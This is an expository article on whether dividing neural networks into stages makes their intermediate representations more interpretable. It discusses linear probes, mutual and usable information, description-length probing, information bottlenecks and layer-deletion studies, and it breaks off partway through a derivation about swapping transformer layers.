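# Do Staged Neural Networks Have More Interpretable Intermediate Representations?

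## What a staged network is and what makes an internal state readable

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a recording, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, its activations, from the list before it. The lists between input and output are the network's intermediate representations, and people usually cannot interpret them. Training adjusts the network's weights until the output is correct, and nothing in that process favours intermediate representations that are meaningful to people. Some designers divide a network into stages, so that an early stage encodes the raw input and a later one builds more abstract features from the encoding. The question is whether this division makes the intermediate representations easier to interpret.

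### A speech network in two parts

*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) describes a speech network that is a good first example. Its input is a raw waveform with 16,000 samples a second. Five convolutional layers, which slide small filters along the signal, shorten it by a factor of 160 and produce one vector of 512 numbers for every 10 milliseconds of sound. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) then processes these vectors in order, updating a running summary of 256 numbers at each step. Training uses no labels. Given the summary, the network has to pick out the true vector for a later step, up to 120 milliseconds ahead, from a set that also contains decoys.

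A staged network is one that its designer has divided into parts, called stages, with a defined point where one stage's output becomes the next stage's input. The data passed at that point is the interface. In the speech network, the convolutional layers form the embedding stage, which turns raw input into vectors of 512 numbers. The GRU is the higher-level stage, which computes more abstract features from those vectors. The stream of vectors between the two stages is the interface.

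### Three ways to divide a network

One way to stage a network is through its training. Most networks learn end to end, meaning that a single error at the output produces a gradient that runs backwards through every layer and determines how each weight should change. Van den Oord et al. trained their encoder and GRU jointly in this way. *Putting An End to End-to-End* (Löwe, O'Connor and Veeling, 2019) splits the same kind of network by depth into modules and puts a block between them that passes activations forward unchanged but sets the gradient to zero on the way back. This gradient isolation means that each module needs its own objective and that an error in a later module never changes an earlier module's weights.

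A designer can also divide a network by supervision, by fixing what the interface must contain. Concept bottleneck models are the usual example, and their interface consists of scores for human-named concepts. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026) separates interpretable architectures into a backbone, a map from the backbone's output to concepts, and a map from concepts to the prediction. In a concept bottleneck, the map to concepts is a weighted sum followed by a squashing function. A probe attached to a finished network does the same arithmetic and differs only in its loss, so a diagram of the connections may not reveal a division by supervision.

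Division by wiring leaves out connections so that some inputs or streams cannot mix before a chosen point. Neural additive models, which Barbiero also diagrams, give each concept its own small network and add up the results. The speech encoder in van den Oord and colleagues' network also fits loosely, since each of its vectors depends on a short window of sound and only the GRU connects distant moments. Their network is divided by wiring but not by training, so it can serve as the "undivided" control only in a study of training.

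An ordinary fifty-layer network is not a network of fifty stages, because the designer has not singled out any of the outputs passed between layers, and the training objective does not apply directly to any of them. Alain and Bengio (2016) make this point about image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. The loss pushes the last layer to make the classes linearly separable, and any such separability in earlier layers "happens only as a by-product". Their measurements show that this by-product can be large.

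### Information in bits

Several measures of readability rest on three quantities from information theory. The entropy of a variable is the average uncertainty about its value:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. The speech data that van den Oord and his co-authors used has 251 speakers, and identifying one of them takes just under 8 bits if all are equally frequent.

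Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

$H(X|Y)$ stands for the uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

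The KL divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to encode data that follow a distribution $p$ with a code designed for $q$. It is zero only when the two distributions agree, and swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes it. Training objectives often use it as a penalty to keep activations near a chosen distribution. Mutual information is a special case. *Learning Speaker Representations with Mutual Information* (2018) expresses it as the divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent.

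Two fair coins tossed separately carry 0 bits of information about each other. If they always match, each carries 1 bit about the other, which is the maximum. If they match nine times out of ten, the four outcomes have probabilities 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, compared with 0.25 each for independent coins. The divergence between these two distributions is 0.9 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05/0.25), or about 0.53 bits, so a guess that is right 90% of the time corresponds to only about half the maximum information.

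### What studies mean by "readable"

Studies that call a representation interpretable measure different things. The most common test is whether a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the frozen activations of one layer, can decode a property. For activations $h$, the probe computes softmax($Wh + b$), where softmax turns scores into probabilities and training adjusts only $W$ and $b$. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers because they measure the network without affecting it. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, their probes misclassified 94% of validation images after the first block and 31% after the last.

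A probe's accuracy needs a baseline. Van den Oord and colleagues report that a linear probe on the GRU's summary correctly classified speech sounds, out of 41 possibilities, 64.6% of the time, compared with 27.6% for the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. When they gave the classifier one hidden layer, accuracy rose to 72.5%, so the summary also contained some information about speech sounds that a linear probe could not use.

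Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss*, call this first property explicitness, meaning that a simple mapping can recover the value of a factor (an underlying property such as vowel or speaker) from the representation. Other papers use the word more loosely. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) defines it as the information a representation holds about a factor divided by the factor's entropy, which does not itself require a simple mapping. *L-VAE* (2025) describes it as the ability to recover the input. An explicitness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the study used.

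Compactness, the most disputed requirement, is that a property be encoded in one dimension or a few. A property can be perfectly decodable and still be spread over hundreds of dimensions, which makes it hard to study by inspecting individual units. Ridgeway and Mozer give the orientation of an object as a counterexample to the requirement. A single number from 0° to 360° is compact, but it jumps at the end of the range even though the object has barely turned. The pair (sin θ, cos θ) keeps neighbouring orientations close together but needs a second dimension. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020) add in *Measuring Disentanglement* that a facial expression or the phonetic content of speech is unlikely to fit into one dimension.

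Modularity runs in the other direction. It takes a dimension and counts the factors that the dimension carries information about, ideally one at most. Ridgeway and Mozer estimate the mutual information $m_{if}$ between dimension $i$ and each of $N$ factors, call the largest value $\theta_i$, and compute

$$\text{modularity}_i = 1 - \frac{\sum_{f \neq f^*} m_{if}^2}{\theta_i^2\,(N-1)}$$

where $f^*$ is the factor with the largest value. The squares make this a lenient score. A dimension with 0.8 bits about the vowel and 0.2 bits about the speaker, with no other factors in play, gets 0.94. Nor does a high score guarantee that every factor appears somewhere in the representation, which is why Ridgeway and Mozer report explicitness beside it. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) concentrates on modularity alone, as the property that corresponds to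 disentanglement.

A modularity score covers only the factors on the researcher's list. A dimension can score well and still carry information about the microphone, or about the answer that the network is supposed to work out later. A stricter requirement is that a dimension give no information about the input beyond the value of its factor. In concept bottleneck models, a violation of this requirement is called leakage. The requirement is hard to meet with real data. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of fruit photographs, where colour depends on the type of fruit, so a dimension that encodes one inevitably carries information about the other.

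These tests show what a state contains, but not that the rest of the network uses it. Showing that requires a causal intervention, in which a researcher changes the state and observes the output. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of intervention on concept scores. The first replaces a predicted score with the true value, which should correct mistakes in the final answer. The second sets the score to a constant to estimate the concept's average effect on the answer.

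In the sense most people have in mind, a state is readable if a person understands it. Barbiero and colleagues complain that the field has no agreed definition of interpretability and offer one. They call a model interpretable to a user if, for any input, the model's result, expressed in the user's terms, matches the result the user reaches from the input in those terms. On this definition, interpretability depends on the user and comes in degrees. Checking it directly on every input is infeasible, since even a 10 by 10 image of black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10³⁰.

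Their remedy amounts to an argument for staging. If the prediction $Y$ depends on the input $X$ only through a small set of concepts $C$, a user has to check only the combinations of concepts, and ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations. Formally, the conditional mutual information must be zero, $I(Y;X|C) = 0$, so the input adds no information about the prediction once the concepts are known. The argument seems right, but it reduces the checking only for the later stage, from concepts to prediction. The user still has to check whether the score for "red", which is computed from pixels, tracks redness.

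The condition also does not distinguish staged networks from ordinary ones. Any complete layer of a plain feed-forward network satisfies it, since everything downstream depends on that layer, yet the layer may still be unreadable. Some networks with a concept layer also fail the condition. Steerling-8B, which Barbiero calls the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design, computes concept scores for each token, subtracts the concept part from the token's vector to obtain a remainder, and adds the remainder back before the output layer. The output therefore depends on the remainder as well as the concepts, so the concepts are not the whole interface.

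### A representation that passes one test and fails another

Suppose a recording has two factors, the vowel (0 or 1) and the speaker (0 or 1), and all four combinations are equally common. One representation stores the pair (vowel, speaker). Another stores the vowel and a number that is 0 if the vowel and speaker have the same value and 1 if they differ. Both hold 1 bit about the vowel and 1 bit about the speaker, so by mutual information they are equally good.

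A linear probe identifies the speaker from the plain pair without error. From the scrambled pair it gets at most three of the four combinations right, because no straight line separates the two speakers. Yet the scrambled pair passes the modularity test as defined above, since its first number carries 1 bit about the vowel and none about the speaker, and its second number, taken alone, carries nothing about either. The problem appears under intervention, because flipping the first number to change the vowel also changes the speaker identified by a later stage that compares the two numbers.

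Ridgeway and Mozer discuss a similar pair of codes. Each contains 1 bit of information about a factor, but only one is linearly separable. They also found that tests conflicted in a trained network, the β-VAE, which compresses and reconstructs its input under a Kullback-Leibler penalty with adjustable weight β. On images of video-game characters, a higher β improved modularity but worsened explicitness. One measure also can't safely replace the others. Carbonneau and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of six metrics, five of which agreed on a simple set of drawn shapes but correlated only mildly on more realistic data.

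### The comparison that would settle the question

To credit a division with a gain in readability, a researcher needs two networks with the same layers, the same data and the same added constraints, one divided and one not, and has to apply the same measure to both. The speech work comes closest to a full set. Denoodt, de Boer and Oramas (2024), in *Smooth InfoMax*, took the gradient-isolated design and added a penalty meant to make every stage easier to interpret, which gives four possible cases:

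| | No added constraint | Constraint at every stage |
|---|---|---|
| Trained end to end | van den Oord and colleagues | a toy example only, from Denoodt and colleagues |
| Gradient-isolated | Löwe and colleagues | Denoodt and colleagues |

Comparing the entries in the left column shows the effect of the division, and comparing those in the bottom row shows the effect of the constraint. The left column does not fully separate the effect of the division from other changes, because isolated modules need their own objectives. Löwe and colleagues therefore both blocked the gradient and gave every module a prediction task that the end-to-end network has only at the top. A stricter control would keep all the local tasks and let the gradient through. For division by supervision, the matching control is a network that learns the same concept labels as a side task but does not have to compute its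 answer from them. For division by wiring, it is the same network with the missing connections restored.

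## What information theory can and cannot say about readability

A fair comparison of a divided and an undivided network needs one measure that applies to both. Mutual information is a poor measure of readability, even though it can be measured in bits for either network and does not depend on a particular probe. The reason follows from a basic theorem about mutual information.

### A later stage cannot add information

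Let $X$ be the input, $Z_1$ the interface and $Z_2$ a state in the higher-level stage. If everything that the later stage receives comes through the interface, $Z_2$ depends on $X$ only through $Z_1$, and the data-processing inequality holds:

$$I(X;Z_2) \le I(X;Z_1)$$

The proof is short. There are two ways to split up the information that $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ jointly carry about $X$:

$$I(X;Z_1) + I(X;Z_2|Z_1) = I(X;Z_2) + I(X;Z_1|Z_2)$$

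The second term on the left is zero, because $Z_2$ adds no information about the input once $Z_1$ is known. The last term on the right cannot be negative. The same argument works for any property of the input, such as the vowel or the speaker.

So when a probe does better on the later stage than on the interface, the later stage has put information about the property into a form the probe can use, without adding any. Alain and Bengio arrived at linear probes from this inequality, and they found the effect even in a small digit classifier with random, untrained weights, where the probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers. They illustrate the point with a photograph of a lion beside a hexadecimal dump of the file. The dump contains at least as much information, but a person couldn't recognize the lion from it quickly enough to escape.

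The inequality applies only to the complete interface. In the speech network from the previous section, the interface is the whole stream of vectors, so the GRU's summary may well contain more information about the speaker than any single 10-millisecond vector. The inequality would also not apply if a shortcut carried raw input around the interface.

### Two encodings with the same bits

In the vowel-and-speaker example from the previous section, let $a$ be the speaker and $b$ the vowel, two independent fair bits. The plain encoding stores $(a, b)$, and the scrambled one stores $(a \oplus b,\ b)$, where $\oplus$ is exclusive-or (XOR). Mutual information can't distinguish these two encodings, or any other encoding from an invertible recoding of it.

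Logistic regression, the two-class version of a linear probe, does distinguish them. It computes a score $s = w_1z_1 + w_2z_2 + w_0$ and converts the score into a probability that $a = 1$. On the plain pair, a large weight on the first entry brings the average log loss as close to zero as one likes, so the probe extracts the full bit. On the scrambled pair, the probe needs high scores for (0,1) and (1,0), where $a = 1$, and low scores for (0,0) and (1,1), where $a = 0$. But a weighted sum always satisfies

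$$s(0,1) + s(1,0) = s(0,0) + s(1,1)$$

so any weights that raise the first two scores raise the other two by the same total. Log loss punishes a confident mistake more than it rewards an equally confident correct answer, and the best available setting is to make all the weights zero. The probe then assigns a probability of one half in every case and has a loss of 1 bit, exactly as if it had no access to the encoding. It extracts 0 bits.

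The result looks less severe when measured by accuracy, because a linear rule can still get three of the four cases right. This is one reason to report probe results in bits as well as percentages.

*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) uses XOR as its example of synergy, which is information available only from several variables together. Neither entry of the scrambled pair alone carries any information about $a$.

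### Usable information

The repair is to specify who is reading. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction rules that the reader can use, each of which turns a representation into probabilities. The reader must also be free to ignore the representation. The remaining uncertainty about a property $Y$ is the average log loss of the best rule in the set,

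$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|Z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[Z](Y)\right]$$

and the usable information is the reduction in loss that the representation makes possible:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|Z)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, $\mathcal{V}$-information is ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear predictions of a number, with Gaussian errors of fixed size, $\mathcal{V}$-information is the $R^2$ of linear regression multiplied by the total variance. For logistic regression, it is 1 bit for the plain pair and 0 for the scrambled one.

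Usable information does not obey the data-processing inequality, so processing can increase it. Xu and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with RSA under a known public key. The ciphertext determines the message, so both have the same mutual information with any topic label, but a reader who can't break the cipher learns almost nothing from the ciphertext. Decryption creates usable information, and a higher-level stage can likewise create usable information that was missing from its interface. This is the precise version of the claim that later representations are more readable.

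Usable information has a direction, shown by the arrow in the notation. It may be easy to predict a label from a representation but impossible to recover the representation from the label. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also points out that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high mutual information but low usable information, as in the XOR case.

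Usable information is also easier to estimate. For $n$ samples, Xu and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$ the error is at most

$$4\,\mathfrak{R}_n + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $B$ bounds the size of the log-probabilities, and $\mathfrak{R}_n$ measures how flexible the set of rules is. For most simple readers, both terms shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. An ordinary probe trained on log loss already estimates the quantity.

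### Counting the effort of reading

A flexible probe creates a different problem, because it may learn the task by itself. Researchers test for this with a control task, in which they assign every word type a random tag and train the probe to predict it, so any success comes from memorising words. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, found that accuracy distinguishes poorly between real tasks and control tasks, and proposed counting the bits needed to transmit the labels instead.

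Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the representations $x_{1:n}$, but only the sender has the labels $y_{1:n}$. A shared classifier lets the sender transmit them in $-\sum_i \log_2 p(y_i|x_i)$ bits, which is the classifier's log loss. The receiver doesn't have the classifier yet, however, so the total has to include its cost. One method, the variational code, charges for the weights directly:

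$$L^{var} = D_{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_{i}\log_2 p_\theta(y_i|x_i)$$

where $\alpha$ is a distribution over weights that both sides agreed on beforehand and $\beta$ is the distribution after training. The online code charges for data. The sender transmits a first block of $t_1$ labels, out of $K$ possible ones, without any model. Both sides then train on what they have, use the result to encode the next block, and repeat:

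$$L^{online} = t_1\log_2 K + \sum_{s=2}^{S} \ell_s$$

Here $\ell_s$ is the log loss on block $s$, in bits, of a probe trained on all the blocks before it. If the representation makes the labels easy to learn, the probe can learn them from a small block, and the later blocks take few bits to encode. On average, the number of bits saved compared with coding the labels without the representation can't exceed the mutual information, so codelength measures how much of that information a learner can extract without needing too much data.

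Voita and Titov applied both codes to ELMo, a language model with an embedding layer (layer 0) and two layers that take context into account. Their probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The codelengths below are for the variational code, in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, part of speech | Accuracy, random tags | Codelength, part of speech | Codelength, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
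| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

On the embedding layer, the probe predicted random tags more accurately than real ones, but the random tags took 64% more bits to encode. Accuracy was about the same on layers 1 and 2, but part of speech took about a fifth more bits to extract from layer 2. The online code gave the same ordering.

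### What a layer adds beyond the embeddings

For a staged network, the natural baseline for a later state is the embedding it came from. The usual practice is to probe both and subtract the embedding's score from the later state's. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can mislead. Suppose a layer encodes part of speech only for words whose identity doesn't determine it, such as "run". The layer has information that the embedding lacks, but because most words are unambiguous, it scores below the embedding and the difference is negative.

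Their method gives the probe the baseline $B$ in both runs. One probe receives the baseline together with the representation $\phi(X)$, and the other receives the baseline and a block of zeros:

$$\text{Perf}([B;\phi(X)]) - \text{Perf}([B;\mathbf{0}])$$

With log loss as the performance measure, the difference estimates the conditional usable information $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|B,\phi(X))$. In ELMo, simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits of coarse part-of-speech information for layer 1 and 0.16 for layer 2. Conditioning on the embeddings gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent decline came from losing information the embeddings already provided. RoBERTa, a twelve-layer language model, showed the same pattern for part of speech. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning made no difference.

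These gains mix the effect of added information with the effect of a change of form. The baseline was the embedding of one word, while the later layers had access to the whole sentence, so they could contribute information that the baseline lacked. If the baseline were the complete interface, the conditional mutual information would be zero by the data-processing inequality, and any positive conditional usable information would have to come from a change of form. That would be a cleaner test for a staged network, but the result would still depend on the probe. With $b$ as the baseline and $a \oplus b$ as the representation, the representation adds 0 bits about $a$ for a linear probe and 1 bit for a probe with a suitable hidden layer.

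### Who is the reader?

Researchers do not agree on which family of probes is correct. Hewitt and colleagues cite arguments for both simple and complex probes and do not pick one. They treat the choice as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property. A linear probe tests whether the property lies along a direction, and a bad score refutes only that hypothesis. By the data-processing inequality, the input always contains at least as much information as any layer. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that probes should not try to estimate mutual information, which seems right, while some researchers have concluded that probing is pointless.

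Results depend less on the choice of probe when they are measured by codelength. Voita and Titov found that codelength was stable across ten probe settings for which accuracy varied. But as Hewitt and colleagues note, someone still has to choose a family of probes, and the description length assigned to each probe plays the same role as a restriction on the family.

A person who inspects one unit at a time is a weaker reader than a linear probe. If a layer stores the two fair bits as $(a+b,\ a-b)$, a linear probe recovers $a$ exactly by adding the entries and halving. Someone who looks only at $a+b$ learns $a$ when the sum is 0 or 2, which happens half the time, and learns nothing about $a$ when it is 1. That person gets 0.5 bits on average, and would get the same from $a-b$ alone. A claim that staging helps people therefore needs either a test with a reader more like a person than a linear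 probe is, or evidence that linear probes and people agree.

Readability depends as much on the property being decoded as on the decoder. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how well a linear decoder reconstructs a convolutional layer's input patch from the layer's output. Across nine image classifiers, the share of variance recovered generally fell with depth. Among layers that process more than one position at a time, it began near 1.0 and ended between 0.1 and 0.4 in seven of the nine. One of these was ResNet-50, in which Alain and Bengio found that the image's class became steadily easier to decode, so its deeper layers were more readable for class and less readable for detail. Spiridonov and colleagues also ran every layer with random weights to separate the effects of training from those of the architecture.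 The difference between trained and random weights had the same sign with the linear decoder and the widest nonlinear one in 18 of 20 cases, so here at least the choice of decoder rarely changed the conclusion.

### The information bottleneck

One popular argument for readable interfaces is that a good representation should keep what matters for the task and discard the rest. The information bottleneck makes this precise. Gu (2021), in *Explaining Representation by Mutual Information*, writes it as a constrained problem, which is to maximise $I(Z;Y)$, the information about the target, subject to $I(X;Z) \le c$, a limit on the information about the input. Replacing the limit with a price $\lambda$ per bit gives

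$$\max\; I(Z;Y) - \lambda\, I(X;Z)$$

Since $I(Z;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|Z)$ and the data fix $H(Y)$, this is the same as minimising $H(Y|Z) + \lambda I(X;Z)$. By the data-processing inequality, $Z$ cannot carry more information about the target than about the input, so at $\lambda \ge 1$ every bit costs at least as much as it earns and the best representation is a constant. (Many papers use $\beta$ for $1/\lambda$ and some use it for $\lambda$, so a "high β" can mean weak or strong compression.)

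Neither term is easy to compute, so in practice a network minimises an upper bound. It needs a decoder $g(y|z)$ and a fixed reference distribution $\nu(z)$:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log g(Y|Z)] = H(Y|Z) + \mathbb{E}\,D_{KL}(P_{Y|Z}\,\|\,g)$$

$$\mathbb{E}\,D_{KL}(P_{Z|X}\,\|\,\nu) = I(X;Z) + D_{KL}(P_Z\,\|\,\nu)$$

Adding the first line to $\lambda$ times the second gives the bottleneck objective plus two nonnegative penalties. Networks trained on this sum are called variational information bottlenecks (VIBs). Their encoder outputs a mean and a variance and samples $Z$ from them, because without noise the compression term can be infinite for a real-valued code.

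The bottleneck objective does not depend on the form of the encoding. If the target is the pair of bits $(a,b)$, the encodings $(a,b)$ and $(a\oplus b, b)$ score the same. Form affects the VIB loss through its two extra penalties. The first is large when the decoder can't use the encoding, and the second discourages dependence between dimensions if they are independent under the reference distribution $\nu$. When a VIB is more readable than an ordinary network, its decoder and reference distribution are a substantial part of the reason.

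A stage boundary by itself does not penalize the information that passes through it. The speech network's interface passes on 100 vectors of 512 numbers each second, or 51,200 numbers for an input of 16,000 samples, so its size does not force any compression. Spiridonov and colleagues saw the same thing inside image classifiers, where a linear decoder could recover nearly everything, at any depth, from layers with more output channels than the effective dimension of their input patches. A designer can also put a bottleneck in the middle of an undivided network, or vary its strength from one input to the next, so staging and bottlenecks do not imply each other.

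Even a real bottleneck may make a representation less readable. If the target is the vowel, the objective penalises information about the speaker, even though a person might want to find that information in the representation. The bottleneck does help with the strict requirement that a representation carry nothing beyond its intended content.

### Training representation and compression separately

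Most bottleneck networks learn what to represent and how much to keep at the same time, which makes it hard to tell the two effects apart. Tavakoli and Bose (2026) separate them in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?* They first train an image classifier $F$ on log loss, with no penalty on information, and freeze it. For each value of $\lambda$, they then train a small compressor and decoder on $F$'s output.

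Their theory turns on a quantity that they call the sufficiency deficit,

$$\epsilon_F = I(X;Y|F(X))$$

which is the information about the target that the first stage has lost. If it is zero, the frozen first stage costs nothing at any $\lambda$. The reason is that a compressor can imitate any code computed from the raw input by drawing from the average distribution of that code given $F(X)$. The imitation carries no more information about the input, and because $F(X)$ already contains everything about the target, it is just as useful. If the deficit is positive, the loss stays below a bound that shrinks to zero with $\epsilon_F$.

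The experiments used four image datasets and eight values of $\lambda$. Averaged over these, the separated networks reached 65.6% accuracy, compared with 57.3% for the VIBs, which were trained end to end for each value, and 60.9% for a single network that received $\lambda$ as an extra input. Most of the advantage came under strong compression, where the VIBs collapsed. At the strongest compression setting, with all four datasets pooled, a VIB scored 12.6%, close to chance, and the separated network scored 51.9%. The separated version also needed 7.7 times fewer arithmetic operations and about half the training time.

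It did worse on some measures. Its probabilities were less well calibrated, and when Tavakoli and Bose compared networks at the same measured rate, the end-to-end VIBs had lower log loss at rates above about 3 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). The guarantee is also loose in practice. On photographs of house numbers, the estimated deficit was 0.025 nats, but the corresponding bound on the loss was 0.59. The frozen classifier's log loss was 0.92.

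This is good evidence that a division and a bottleneck are separate design choices, but Tavakoli and Bose did not measure readability. Their interface is easy to read mainly because it consists of ten class probabilities, which are already the answer.

In one example, the XOR problem reappears in a new place. The input is two random signs, and the target is their product, flipped 10% of the time. A first stage that outputs the product has a deficit of zero. A compressor that flips the sign at random with the right probability is optimal. One that adds Gaussian noise falls short whenever the penalty per bit is below 0.64, even though its input contains all the available information about the target. The content of an interface therefore guarantees little if the next component can't process it in the right way.

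### Estimating the bits

All this assumes that someone can compute mutual information, which for high-dimensional activations is mostly untrue.

The simplest estimator is binning, which divides each activation's range into intervals and counts how often each combination occurs. As the number of dimensions grows, the number of combinations soon exceeds the number of samples. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, tested the counting step on random bits with known entropy. With 1,000 samples, the estimate was already too low at seven or eight dimensions. It then levelled off near $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits, because nearly every sample was unique, whereas the true entropy of 20 fair bits is 20 bits. They calculate that a layer of only eight units at 8-bit precision would need around $10^{35}$ samples.

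Nearest-neighbour estimators avoid bins by inferring the density around each sample from the distance to its closest neighbours, but Xu and colleagues note that these estimators do not scale to high dimensions. Westphal and colleagues kept to binning because rerunning the alternatives at every training step would have been too slow and unstable.

Variational estimators train a second network to compute a bound. The best known is InfoNCE, which is also the training loss of the speech network. Given a context $c$, the network has to pick the true vector $x^+$ out of $N$ candidates by means of a score $f$:

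$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{f(x^+,c)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(x_j,c)}\right], \qquad I(x;c) \ge \log_2 N - L$$

The fraction is at most 1, so the loss can't go below zero and the estimate can't exceed $\log_2 N$. With 128 candidates the ceiling is 7 bits. Identifying one of the 251 speakers in the speech data takes just under 8 bits, so even a perfect score would not show that the representation identifies the speaker. Each additional bit requires twice as many candidates. The representation may hold far more information than the estimate can reach. Löwe and colleagues train each isolated module on a loss of this kind, so those losses are weak evidence of how much information each module keeps. Another variational bound, NWJ, has no such ceiling, but according to Xu and colleagues its variance grows at least exponentially with the true mutual information.

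Some researchers replace mutual information altogether. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) checks whether samples with similar representations also have similar labels. It computes a matrix $K$ of similarities between the representations and a matrix $L$ of similarities between the labels, centres them with a matrix $H$, and compares them:

$$\text{HSIC} = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\text{tr}(KHLH)$$

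*Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) lists a bottleneck objective, $\text{nHSIC}(z;x) - \beta\,\text{nHSIC}(z;y)$, in which normalised HSIC replaces both information terms. Training minimises this difference. HSIC needs no density estimate, but it is not measured in bits and depends on how similarity is defined. If similarity is a plain dot product, HSIC between the scrambled pair and $a$ is zero. With a Gaussian similarity of width 1, it is about a quarter of the value for the plain pair, and with width 0.5, about three quarters. HSIC therefore responds to form, unlike mutual information, but the strength of the response depends on the width the experimenter chooses.

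### Do networks compress as they learn?

These estimation problems underlie a long dispute. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby plotted $I(X;Z)$ against $I(Z;Y)$ for each layer of a small network during training. They reported that both quantities rose at first and that $I(X;Z)$ then fell slowly. They proposed that this compression is why deep networks generalise to new data. If they were right, ordinary training would create a bottleneck even if the designer didn't build one in.

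Saxe and colleagues soon produced counterexamples. Westphal and colleagues report that compression appeared in networks with tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 and 1, but not in networks with ReLU units, whose output has no upper limit, although the ReLU networks generalised well. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had attributed compression to the randomness of training on small batches, but according to *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026), Saxe and colleagues saw similar behaviour when every step used all the data. However, Spiridonov and colleagues cite a 2019 study that found compression with ReLU units when part of the input was irrelevant to the task.

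A more basic objection is that in a network without noise, a continuous input generally gives an infinite $I(X;Z)$, which can't fall. Binning the activations makes the number finite, but it then drops whenever activations bunch together, as those of tanh units do at their limits. On this view, the plots show the geometry of the activations. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) takes up this geometric account and links late compression to shrinking variance within each class.

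Westphal and colleagues reran the early experiments with five types of unit, and the standard measure again showed compression only for tanh. Their own measure, based on synergy, showed compression for all five. But it measures a different quantity and is still estimated by binning, so this result doesn't confirm the original claim.

Nothnagel and Geiger avoided the infinity by training 375 networks with binary activations, for which $I(X;Z)$ is the entropy of the layer. They mostly measured layers of ten units or fewer, which are narrow enough for this entropy to be estimated. Compression was common, with the information ending at least 25% below its peak in a large majority of cases. The rank correlation between $I(X;Z)$ and accuracy varied widely, from −0.76 for one design on handwritten digits to +0.86 for another on pictures of clothing. A positive value means that the more compressed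 networks tended to do worse. A layer can lose information because it has dropped irrelevant detail or because it has failed to learn the task, and $I(X;Z)$ can be the same in both cases.

For digits, one of their layers finished with slightly more than $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, which suggests that it had nearly collapsed to ten patterns, one per digit. A person could decode such a layer with a ten-line lookup table. But the patterns could still be arbitrary ten-bit strings in which no single unit means anything, and the layer would retain almost no information about the slant or thickness of the handwriting.

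## Stages that form in ordinary networks without being built in

A network built without stages may still develop something like them during ordinary training. If so, building in stages improves interpretability only if the resulting intermediate states are more readable than those an undivided network already forms.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Much of the evidence comes from transformers, the design behind most language models. A transformer keeps one vector for each token (a word or a piece of a word). Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vectors, written together as $h$:

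$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell)$$

In the update, attention moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, transforms each token's vector separately. Because every layer only adds to a running total, a researcher can delete one by leaving out its update, and the rest of the network still runs.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, removed each layer in turn from four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models. In a second test, they swapped neighbouring layers. On text from a corpus of one million tokens, the altered models kept 72–95% of the original prediction accuracy without retraining, and models with more layers were less affected.

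Deletion tests whether a layer's update matters. Swapping keeps both updates and tests whether they depend on each other. Reversing layers 1 and 2 changes the result by

$$\big[f_2(h+f_1(h)) - f_2(h)\big] - \big[f_1(h+f_2(h)) - f_1(h)\big]$$

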